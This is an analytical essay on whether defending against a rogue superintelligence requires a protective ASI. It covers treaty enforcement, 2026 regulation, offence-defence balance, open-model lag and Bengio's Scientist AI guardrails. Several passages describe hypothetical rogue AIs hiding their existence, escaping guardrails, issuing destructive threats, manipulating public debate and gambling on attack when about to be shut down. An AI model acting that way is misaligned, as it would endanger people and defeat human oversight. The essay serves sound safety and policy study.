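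An undetected project might fail to build an ASI, or it might build one and keep control of it. If one undetected project in four produced an ASI and half of those ASIs went rogue, the chance of a rogue ASI from this source over ten years would be about 5 per cent with 90 per cent detection and 0.5 per cent with 99 per cent. A secret project would be less likely to succeed than an open one because it would have fewer chips and fewer outside experts. It would also be more likely to lose control of an ASI it did build, since nobody outside could point out its mistakes.

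The calculation leaves out stolen weights and existing models, and it assumes that every detected project is stopped. With these figures, the 20 actors would start an average of four projects in ten years, and inspectors would detect between three and four of them. Governments would have to stop every detected project, including any run by a nuclear power. The history of nuclear weapons suggests that stopping the projects could be harder than finding them.

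Anyone who accepts numbers of this size should accept the first premise, that a rogue ASI may appear even with rules in force. To reject it, they would probably have to believe both that detection can be nearly perfect and that the treaty would need to last only a few years.

### The rules in force by December 2026

No country had anything close to the treaty in the calculation. The strongest general law was the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. That is ten times the level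 at which MIRI's draft would forbid training. The Act also exempts AI made solely for military or national security purposes, so it would not cover a government's secret project.

The United States relied mostly on promises. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

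Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much harsher law that month. It would permanently ban ASI, pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. The bill was unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would also have the United States seek international cooperation, but Trump had just told the United Nations that his country rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

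In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban ASI, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. The bill defines ASI by its ability to seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting round the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It would also let ministers monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources needed to build one. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the government to support the bill, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Parliament had scheduled its next debate on the bill for 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted little further progress without government support.

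A committee of MPs wanted a regulator with legal power to pause risky training and block a model's release, which is short of a ban. Without such a law, the UK AI Security Institute still depends on companies' cooperation. At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction, and he promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the compact's aims as human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. They don't include a limit on how capable an AI may become.

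### What came of the US-China talks

MIRI's draft depends on the United States and China to lead it, so their talks matter more than any national law. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to continue the talks. The White House said the new dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries also planned a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

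US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the incident channel could work, both governments would have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on (*US, China plan AI incident channel*).

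Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In the Chinese account, published in Global Times as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control.

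This is worth having, because it could prevent a war that neither side wanted. But it doesn't limit what anyone may train, and it doesn't give inspectors access to data centres. Three days before the meeting, the United States had announced its new chip restrictions, which Beijing objected to. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

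Still, MIRI's plan doesn't require a full treaty at once. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with openness and confidence-building and adding restrictions later, as past arms agreements did. An incident channel could be an early step. But training may get cheaper faster than governments come to trust each other.

### The dispute over a ban

Some critics think nobody could enforce a ban. The conservative opinion piece *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (RedState, 2026) objects to the Sanders bill because the United States has no authority over what other countries build. This is a fair point about one country's law. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple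 of years before someone else caught up. They therefore insist on global enforcement.

Other critics think a ban would do harm even if it worked, and Scher and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that their treaty would give up useful AI and America's lead, that inspectors might leak secrets, and that governments could abuse the power to monitor computers and researchers. But they argue that the present course is worse for freedom, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of an ASI.

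A ban that only careful developers obeyed could be worse than none. If they stopped and a secret project did not, the first ASI would belong to people who had already broken a treaty, and nobody would have a system that could match it. This risk is the main reason to want a protective ASI despite a ban. Bessent made a milder version of the argument about present-day AI when he said that America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for its own laboratories to stay ahead.

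Supporters of a ban reply that it has to last only until researchers know how to build ASI safely, and that a slightly imperfect treaty could hold that long. The strength of this reply depends on how long the research takes. With 90 per cent detection, the invented figures above give an 11 per cent chance of an undetected project in three years and a 70 per cent chance in thirty. Scher and colleagues say that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want to be ready for decades.

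They also have good reason to oppose an exception for a protective ASI. Building one would take the same chips and much of the same research as building any other ASI, so an inspector could not easily tell a defensive project from an offensive one. Neither the United States nor China would believe the other's description of its project. If the United States were allowed to build a defensive ASI, China would want one too, and the ban would then apply only to countries too weak to demand an exception.

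The draft allows for ASI eventually. Scher and colleagues list conditions that might end the ban, including years of success in solving alignment problems and a globally monitored project that proceeds cautiously. Such a project could produce a protective ASI, so the disagreement is partly about when to build one and who should monitor the work.

The treaty could also collapse before those conditions were met. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project will build ASI against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves. If they chose to build it, they would start late because the treaty would have held back much of the research they needed. They would also have to rely on whatever safety methods existed at the time.

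## How capable the defender must be

Leaders who built an ASI because a treaty was failing would be betting that nothing weaker could protect them. A rogue AI would face many opponents at once, and at first they would own nearly all of the world's computers, money and factories. The bet therefore seems less safe than it would in a contest between two minds, which the smarter one would win.

### The case for parity

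Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has made the best-known argument that equal ability would be enough. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, and humans with aligned AIs control the other 99 per cent. The humans split into 99 groups with 1 per cent each. If every group is as good at gaining influence as the unaligned AI, by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, so together the humans should keep 99 per cent.

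The argument depends on Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption that whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain influence, humans with aligned AI and equal resources can do too. For example, if the unaligned AI gets rich by trading shares and spends the profits on data centres, an aligned AI can make the same trades and pay the profits to its owners. Christiano adds that the humans need flexible influence, which they can put to any use later, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. An unaligned AI may have precise goals from the start.

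The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, both players have the same moves and an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use it too. Competition between AIs is much messier, and the mathematical results behind Christiano's version cover only narrow types of game. One result applies only if the larger side knows its opponents' strategies in advance. The assumption is best treated as a rule of thumb about contests in which both sides have similar options.

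If the rule of thumb holds, the defenders need no advantage in intelligence and could even afford to be somewhat worse. Suppose that humans get *e* times as much influence from each unit of resources as the unaligned AI does. Their share of the total is then

99*e* / (99*e* + 1)

The defenders keep 99 per cent when *e* is 1, about 91 per cent when they are a tenth as effective, and about half when they are a hundredth as effective.

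This formula treats ability and resources as interchangeable, which they often are not. A hundred club chess players who pooled their ideas would still lose to a top chess program. Greater numbers can probably make up for lower ability in earning money or building factories, but they may not in finding a software flaw that every other searcher has missed.

The formula also leaves out an advantage for the humans. Christiano points out that a majority can stop a minority's plan instead of having to copy it. If people noticed that a rogue AI was buying data centres, they could refuse to sell.

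### Where the symmetry breaks

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The most important is that people might learn to build smart AIs but not aligned ones, in which case the 99 groups would have no AI they could rely on to compete. But the assumption could fail even if alignment were solved.

The argument is about gaining influence, but an attacker can also win by destroying things. Suppose 1 per cent of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99 per cent can't copy this strategy, because carrying out the threat would destroy everything they want to keep. Their only safe option would be to disarm the minority before it could act. Otherwise they would have to give in, or refuse and hope the threat is a bluff.

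People also need food, clean water and safe air, so an AI could harm them by releasing an engineered plague or ruining farmland without harming itself. Christiano notes that an AI may also have weaknesses that people don't. It depends on electricity, chips and the supply chains that replace broken machines, and for now people run all of these. A rogue AI that killed everyone before it had robots to maintain the power stations would soon stop working too. An AI that needs to keep running therefore has a reason to wait, which gives the defenders time to notice it.

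People also spend most of their resources on living. If they put only a tenth of their resources into the contest and the AI put in everything (the case above in which *e* is 0.1), the AI would end up with about 9 per cent of the influence instead of 1 per cent, a loss people could survive.

Requiring human approval could weaken the defender much more. An aligned AI that waits for permission loses time and may also have to give up its best plans. A chess player advised by a superhuman program will lose to an equally strong program if they make only the moves they understand. They could do better by judging advice they don't fully understand, perhaps with other programs checking it, and Christiano expects people to supervise aligned AIs in roughly this way. Nobody knows how well this would work against an opponent that needs no permission.

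All this assumes that the 99 groups know they are in a contest. If the unaligned AI kept its existence secret, they would carry on as usual until it attacked, and if the attack succeeded, they would be too late to copy it.

Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to be a sensible default. Other researchers have looked at the same list of failures and concluded that the assumption is false. They disagree less than it seems, because most of the serious failures involve violence, threats or secrecy. Parity is probably enough for peaceful competition over money and computing power, but defending people against a rogue AI isn't that kind of competition.

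### When attack is easier than defence

The offence-defence balance is the effort an attack takes compared with the effort needed to stop it. For example, one person with a match can burn down a library that a fire brigade might fail to save.

Steve Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that even powerful, well-behaved AIs would often fail to protect the world, partly because the balance between offence and defence would be unfavourable. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of the intellectual work that people do but need not be superintelligent. He also argues that people would not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, that the good AGIs would have limited resources, and that sometimes the only effective defence would be to stop anyone from building the bad AGI.

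The mistrust would be reasonable, because an AGI that asked for control of the electricity grid to protect it would look just like one that wanted the grid for itself. A careful owner would refuse both, but whoever released a bad AGI might not have been careful.

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He sees three other options. Governments could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI. People could rely on friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, meaning they would not let humans correct, override or shut them down. Or the world could build a huge defence system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe. He thinks all three are unlikely to happen. If he is right, making the defender more intelligent would solve only part of the problem, because its owners would also have to give it more freedom than they want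 to.

The law would hold back a defender as well. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) point out that an aligned AI would have to obey the law because a court can punish its owners. A rogue AI, they say, could break into servers and use stolen money to hire people. They consider different forms a defender might take. A private security company could protect its clients' computers but has few rights on anyone else's. An AI police force could act only on its own country's territory and only after the rogue AI had broken a law, so it could not stop one that gained power through lawful persuasion. An army could act abroad but might start a war.

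Barten and Martin also see advantages for the defender. It might have public money, staff, credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, all of which a rogue AI would have to steal or fake. Governments could also pass laws giving defensive AIs more freedom, though Barten and Martin warn that such laws could be dangerous themselves. They conclude that the balance is uncertain.

A toy case shows why the balance between attack and defence matters. Suppose that destroying civilisation takes a score of 100 on some scale of intelligence, that protecting it takes 130, and that the best AIs gain 10 points a year. For three years, some AIs could destroy civilisation and none could protect it. A good AI that scored 110 could not stop a bad AI with the same score. The only remedy in those years would be to keep anyone from building or releasing a bad AI.

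If protection instead takes 100 and destruction takes 130, the good AIs have a three-year head start and could win while being much less capable than the attacker. The premise that only an ASI can stop an ASI is therefore too strong in this case and too weak in the reverse case. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they probably differ for pathogens, software and persuasion. They can also change, because repairing software or cleaning indoor air makes destruction harder.

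### Buterin's reply

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, thinks people can greatly change the balance between attack and defence. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) criticises the scenario of that name by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one version, an AI called Consensus-1 spends months covering the land with factories, then in mid-2030 infects almost everyone with slow, silent biological weapons and triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today. Yet in the same scenario, medicine can cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that a world capable of this could also protect itself much better against disease.

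He gives some rough numbers for airborne diseases. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of four, immediate testing and quarantine by a factor of three, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together that makes

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

A disease spreads only if each infected person infects more than one other on average. For measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, the usual estimate is 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Reducing transmission by a factor of 18 would bring this number down to one or less, so measles would die out, as Buterin says.

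The margin is thin, though. He puts the total reduction at perhaps 10 to 20 times, and with a reduction of 10, measles would still spread. The measures would also have to be almost everywhere. Suppose that a disease would normally pass from each person to 15 others, and that 90 per cent of transmission happens in places where the measures work. Each infected person would then infect

15 × (0.1 + 0.9/18) = 2.25

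others, and the epidemic would keep growing. Coverage would have to reach about 99 per cent to stop it. For a disease that normally passes to three people, 90 per cent coverage would be plenty. An AI designing a weapon would presumably aim for something more like measles, or worse.

Early warning may be the stronger part of Buterin's argument. The attack in the scenario works only if nobody notices the infection before the trigger, and he expects machines that continually sequence viruses from the environment to detect unfamiliar ones. Recognising that a virus is new and spreading takes far less ability than designing it.

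Buterin thinks defenders would only need to make an attack likely to fail at least partly, because an AI that already held a powerful position would not risk losing it. He doesn't claim that people would come through such a war well. The risk of failure would not deter an AI with nothing to lose, and Barten and Martin suggest that an AI about to be shut down might gamble on a small chance of success.

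Buterin admits he is more optimistic than most experts about defending against cyber attacks. He grants that if only the attacker has a superintelligent bug finder, it will find many bugs. But if everyone has one, developers can use it to find and fix bugs before they release their software. He expects some bugs to survive in unimportant programs, and where people can't state precisely what they want a program to do, but not in the systems that keep people alive. He adds that if millions of superintelligent AIs working at thousands of times human speed could not write secure code, then superintelligence would be much weaker than predicted.

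That last point applies only to new code. Hospitals, water companies and power stations run old software that their owners may never repair, and an attacker can search it for flaws as soon as a better bug-finding tool appears. Even very good security will probably fail somewhere if there are enough targets. If 1,000 critical systems each have an independent 99.9 per cent chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that all of them do is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

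Whether one failure can defeat the whole defence depends on how the defences are combined. Barten and Martin warn that an AI could defeat it by winning in a single area, such as control of one weapon of mass destruction. Buterin says the defence can succeed only if the AI cannot disable every country's defences at once. Suppose there are 20 countries and the AI has an even chance of breaking into each one's systems. If the systems are independent, the chance that it breaks into all of them is about one in a million (0.5²⁰). If all 20 countries bought the same software from the same company, it could be one in two. Using different systems can therefore make up for a lot of weakness in each one, which is why Buterin wants local authorities to run their own physical security instead of depending on one supplier.

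His remaining condition is that the AI does not control public debate so completely that nobody bothers to prepare. Here he accepts a weaker defender. He wants people to have their own AI analysers, which could be a little less intelligent than the AI trying to manipulate them. Spotting manipulation may be easier than inventing it, although nobody has tested this against a superintelligence. He thinks getting such tools to politicians, officials and programmers would be a good start.

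Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, objected in a comment on Barten and Martin's post that arguments like Buterin's apply to AGI but not to an ASI that can invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. He expects such defences to add months or years of safety. The objection is serious because nobody can build a sensor for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. But it is hard to test, since one can always imagine an opponent clever enough to defeat any defence.

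Buterin acknowledges that defence becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even roughly keeps up. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the world in factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put filters and sensors in its buildings, unless it is years behind. This makes him wary of the plan to build one dominant, well-behaved AI to protect humanity, because nobody could resist it if it turned out to be misaligned.

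### How large the gap is now

On 29 May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. They used an index that combines many tests of ability. The average gap on this index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

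The lag gives defenders a head start. Suppose that a company trains a model that is good enough at finding software flaws to be dangerous. It lets trusted organisations use the model to repair their systems, which is called hardening. About four months later, anyone can download a model that is just as good. If hardening takes six months, the world is open to attack for

6 − 4 = 2 months.

Epoch AI earlier estimated the lag at three months. Its *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on Epoch's test of whether models understand photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, perhaps because developers train their models to do well on them. If so, the lag could be nearly eight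 months rather than the four Epoch estimates.

| Lag of open models | Exposure if hardening takes 6 months | Exposure if it takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | none | 5 months |
| 8 months | none | 4 months |

The six- and twelve-month figures are invented, and they may be far too short for old industrial equipment. The calculation also assumes that the company tells the defenders at once. If it keeps the model secret for three months while it prepares a product, the defenders may lose three of their four months.

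A lag in months does not measure how much better the leading model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index, on which the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. In June 2026, defenders with the best closed model would have had a real advantage over attackers with the best open one.

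All these figures apply to an attacker who waits for a public release. A thief who stole the weights of a leading model would have no lag. An accident could be worse, because the rogue system might be a leading company's newest model, and everyone else would be defending themselves with something older. The defenders would then have the four-month lag. The company might have an equally good model, but it would probably hesitate to use it if it came from the same training that had just gone wrong.

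### What rapid self-improvement would do to a lead

So far, the laggards have stayed within a few months of the leaders. That could change if AI systems took over the research that improves them. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), by Alan Chan, Christoph Winter, Andrew Barto and colleagues, warns that this could compress years of progress into months or less. Its co-authors include Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The company researchers signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

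Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. Chan and colleagues argue that full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because a company can copy an AI researcher and run the copies in parallel. These would build better AI researchers, which would speed up the work again. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that in August 2026 its systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Anthropic measured this itself, and the remaining work may be the hardest to automate.

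An invented example shows what such a loop would do to a lead. Suppose that one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and that each new generation halves the time needed for the next. The leader finishes its first five generations after

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 23.25 months.

A rival follows the same path four months behind. At first, four months is a third of a generation. When the leader finishes its fifth generation, the rival has finished only its second and is working on its third. The lag is still four months, but the leader is now about three generations ahead. The rival would reach the fifth generation four months later unless the leader stopped it.

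Chan and colleagues say that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. If the leader were a rogue AI, Buterin's second-strongest AI would no longer be close behind. Hardening would also fall further behind, because owners would install repairs no faster than before.

Nobody knows whether the loop would run like this. Each generation would take less time than the last only if the speedup in research outweighed the added difficulty of the next improvement. Chan and colleagues think preliminary evidence suggests the loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. According to InfoCom, they also accept that these obstacles, or a shortage of hardware, could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. If each generation took slightly longer than the last, a four-month lead would matter less over time.

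Physical industry might also slow the effects. MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026) reports the paper's warning that new technologies could take time to arrive because somebody has to build their supply chains. That would equally delay a rogue AI that needed robots or new weapons and anyone trying to fit millions of air filters. It would do little to delay a cyber attack or a persuasion campaign, so a rogue AI that improved quickly would probably gain an advantage in those areas first.

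If one side has a large enough lead, striking first may matter more than being well defended. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd worries that a world in which many people control AIs that can improve themselves could end in extinction or permanent tyranny if vicious people order their AI to attack while better people hope for peace. Every AI in his example obeys its owner, and the better people lose because they wait, even though their AIs may be just as capable.

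### When weaker defenders are enough

A weaker defender has its best chance early on. Suppose a rogue AI starts with 10 copies of itself and doubles the number every week, and the defenders can remove 500 copies a week once they know about it. After five weeks there are 320 copies, and the defenders can clear them all. After six weeks there are 640, and the AI adds more copies each week than the defenders can remove. If they could remove 5,000 a week, they could wait eight weeks. Removing copies ten times as fast therefore gives the defenders only three more weeks, while at either rate they could easily clear the copies if they were alerted in the first week. The example assumes the copies don't get better at hiding, which a superintelligence's copies might well do.

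More resources still help, especially when many defenders can work in parallel. A thousand teams with good but not superhuman AIs could check a thousand water systems in the time it takes one brilliant team to check a few. Extra resources help less when the defenders must think of an attack nobody has seen before. A rogue AI that earns or steals enough computing power will also reduce the imbalance in resources that Christiano's argument relies on.

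Physical choke points favour the defenders because they make intelligence less useful. However good its plan, a rogue AI needs electricity and chips, and to make a pathogen it needs laboratory equipment and someone or something to operate it. Defenders who control access to these resources don't have to be smarter than the AI, as long as it can't talk them into granting access or get what it needs another way. These controls are weakest once a rogue AI has its own factories, or human helpers with access.

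Defenders also have to be close enough to the attacker in ability to recognise the threat. With an open model a few months behind the best closed one, they can probably still understand most of the closed model's attacks. If the attacker has gone through several generations of rapid self-improvement, defenders might not know which systems to protect.

The third premise is therefore most likely to be true if a rogue AI is already the most capable system in the world, has improved quickly and has gone unnoticed for long enough to gather resources. Weaker defenders would probably fail against it, but a protective ASI begun at that point would come too late. Developers would have to finish the protective ASI before they knew whether a rogue one was coming, and stay ahead of everyone who might build a rogue one.

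## Whether the defender must act on its own

A defender could know as much as a rogue AI but only answer questions. It might work out how the rogue AI spreads, which machines it will try next and which repair would keep it out, and leave people to act on those answers. If that were enough, the fourth premise would be false, because humanity might need a superintelligence but would not need a superintelligent agent.

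### How Scientist AI works

In *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, Bengio and his co-authors describe Scientist AI, a design for intelligence without agency. It combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions.

The world model weighs each theory by its simplicity and its fit:

P(theory | data) ∝ 2^(−length) × P(data | theory)

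Length is the number of bits it takes to write the theory down, so each extra bit halves the theory's weight before any evidence comes in. The last term is the probability of seeing the data if the theory is true. The symbol ∝ means the weights still have to be scaled to add up to one.

Say a hospital's server slows down every night. The theory that a backup runs at that time takes 10 bits to write down, and the theory that an intruder is copying files takes 13. The backup theory is 3 bits shorter, so it starts out 2³ = 8 times as probable. Engineers then find nightly traffic to an unfamiliar address, which is 20 times as likely under the intruder theory as under the backup theory. The intruder theory is now 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 times as probable as the backup theory. If these are the only two theories, the intruder theory has a probability of about 71 per cent.

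The inference machine does not simply pick the winner. It averages the predictions of all the theories according to their weights. If someone asks whether patients' records will be on sale within a month, the intruder theory might put the chance at 60 per cent and the backup theory at 1 per cent. The answer is then

0.71 × 0.60 + 0.29 × 0.01 ≈ 0.43

or 43 per cent. Ordinary training can leave an AI committed to one of several equally good explanations. That is dangerous if somebody gets hurt under an explanation it ignored.

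Nobody can list every possible theory, so the inference machine would be a neural network that approximates the average. It could train on examples generated by the world model. Bengio and his co-authors compare this to Go, whose rules fit on one page of code. Playing well takes a large network, but the network can learn from games it generates from those rules. They acknowledge that researchers have tried the methods for generating theories only on small, specialised problems.

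Much of the data would be text, and people lie and make mistakes. The system would therefore record that someone claimed the server was safe, and separately estimate whether it was. Bengio compares this to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one (*Introducing LawZero*). He also argues that such a system might withhold what it knows but would not lie (*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, 2025).

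The predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it can't follow an attack unless someone includes the record of the attack so far in each query.

### A guardrail in three steps

Bengio and his co-authors want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents that other people build. Imagine that an agent runs the hospital's network under the rule "do not endanger patients". It suspects that the server holding medical scans is infected, and it proposes to disconnect it. The guardrail would check the proposal in three steps:

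1. It works out what the rule could plausibly mean. On a narrow reading, the rule forbids interrupting treatment that is under way. On a broad reading, it also forbids delaying treatment.
2. It estimates the probability that the action would break the rule on at least one plausible reading. If there is a 1 per cent chance of interrupting treatment and a 20 per cent chance of either interrupting or delaying it, the answer is 20 per cent.
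3. It compares the answer with a threshold that people have chosen. If the hospital chose 5 per cent, the guardrail blocks the action.

A guardrail that considered only the narrow reading would have let the action through.

Blocking an action is not always safe, though. If the server really is infected, leaving it connected could harm more patients than disconnecting it. The more recent design by Bengio and colleagues therefore compares acting with holding back. With *p* for the probability of harm if the system goes ahead and *q* for the probability of harm if it does not, the guardrail blocks the action when

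ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) ≥ α

where α is the threshold. If disconnecting the server has a 20 per cent chance of harming patients and leaving it connected has a 30 per cent chance, the left side is about −1.39 + 0.85 = −0.54. This is below any positive threshold, so the agent may go ahead.

The comparison works less well when doing nothing is very dangerous. If inaction had a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster, an action with a 49 per cent chance would pass, even if another action had only a 5 per cent chance. Bengio and colleagues assume that inaction is the cautious choice, and say that cases where it is itself risky need a separate analysis. A defender under attack by a rogue AI would usually be in that position.

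Small risks can also add up. If an agent takes 100 actions and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, on the harm from the whole deployment. A system's builder would have to show that the limit on each action keeps the total harm below this second limit. This would be harder for a defender that takes thousands of actions an hour.

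The guardrail would also have to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent might get a harmful plan past it. A superintelligent agent would therefore need a superintelligent guardrail.

Even a perfect guardrail would not stop a rogue AI whose operators never installed it, or one that escaped without it. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* about all safeguards that developers build into or around their models. They add that checking individual outputs can miss harm that comes from a series of innocent-looking steps. Scientist AI could reduce this second problem by examining an agent's history as well as its latest action, but only for agents it is allowed to watch.

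Guardrails could still hinder a rogue AI indirectly, because it would need things from other organisations. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio suggests using monitors to reject dangerous inputs to AI agents as well as dangerous outputs. For example, if a cloud company used an agent to handle its orders, a guardrail might stop the agent from renting computers to a rogue AI. But the rogue AI could go to another company without one.

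### What advice alone could achieve

A system that only answers questions could still aid the defense against an outside rogue AI by finding software flaws, helping design vaccines and forecasting attacks. People or simpler agents would act on its answers.

Bengio and his co-authors describe how this could work in science. Scientist AI proposes several theories and suggests the experiment that would best tell them apart. People run the experiment, add the result to the data and repeat the process. If there were eight equally likely explanations for why a vaccine fails in older people, testing them one at a time could take seven experiments. Three would be enough if each ruled out half of the remaining explanations. An agent running the laboratory would add little when the slow part of the work is physical. It could save time between experiments, but cells would still take days to grow and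 clinical trials would still take months.

Looking for software flaws before an attack doesn't need much agency either. The predictor could estimate how likely each part of a program is to contain a serious flaw, and programmers could start with the likeliest parts. It could also predict what an agent will do without being an agent itself. For example, a group of hospitals could give it the record of a rogue AI's last 200 attacks and ask which of their systems the AI will probably attack next. If acting on the forecast would change the rogue AI's plans, the predictor could account for that, because Bengio and colleagues designed it to model the effects of its own answers.

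One objection is that a good answer may involve building an agent. According to *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, if someone asked Scientist AI how to cure cancer, its steps might include making an AI agent to do it. If asked how to stop a rogue AI, it might answer that people should build a protective ASI. That would not be so bad if the answer were honest and easy to understand, since people could refuse, or ask how likely the new agent would be to go rogue.

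A long plan that nobody understands is more worrying. If people carried out every step because the predictor recommended it, they would be turning the predictor into an agent, just as a program can. Bengio and his co-authors concede that asking for plans could bring back some of the dangers of goal-seeking. They propose letting users ask detailed questions about any step, and having a second copy of the system judge whether revealing the answer could cause harm. Both precautions take time, which people may not have once an attack has begun.

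### The case for agents

Zhuo and colleagues argue that computer security has long depended on a shortage of skilled attackers. A sophisticated attack took so much work that attackers saved it for valuable targets and used crude automated tools on everyone else. AI agents could tailor attacks to thousands of targets at once, and this could be profitable even if most attempts failed. If an attempt cost $2 and one in 1,000 succeeded, each success would cost $2,000, and the attacker would profit from any victim worth more than that.

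A large number of attacks is a different problem for human defenders from a fast attack. If a rogue AI attacked 10,000 systems in an hour and a person needed five minutes to decide how to respond to each attack, the defenders would need

10,000 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 830 people.

A large country could find that many people. But if each attack did its damage in two minutes, even a million people would decide too late to prevent it.

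An attacking agent can also adapt. Zhuo and colleagues expect such agents to change their methods when they meet a defence and to behave like ordinary users, so software that looks for signs of known attacks would miss them. A predictor could suggest a new response each time, provided someone kept its record of the attack up to date. A defence that waited for a person to do this at every step would fall behind whenever the attacker changed its methods, because the attacker works at machine speed. A program that updated the record and carried out the responses itself would be an agent.

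These arguments are strongest for fast cyber attacks. Zhuo and colleagues have in mind criminals who want money and lack a state's resources. A rogue ASI would probably be faster and more adaptable than the agents such criminals use, which strengthens the argument from speed. But it might prepare quietly for months. In that case, the defenders would mainly need to notice it, and a predictor could help.

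Zhuo and colleagues want to train agents to attack, but only inside closed, audited practice networks. Developers would then use the findings to train other agents that can only defend. The proposal does not call for letting these defensive agents operate freely on the internet. The attacking agents would have to act, because the best way to learn whether an attacker could exploit a flaw is to try something, see what happens and try again. But they would act on copies of real systems, and people could decide what to do with the results.

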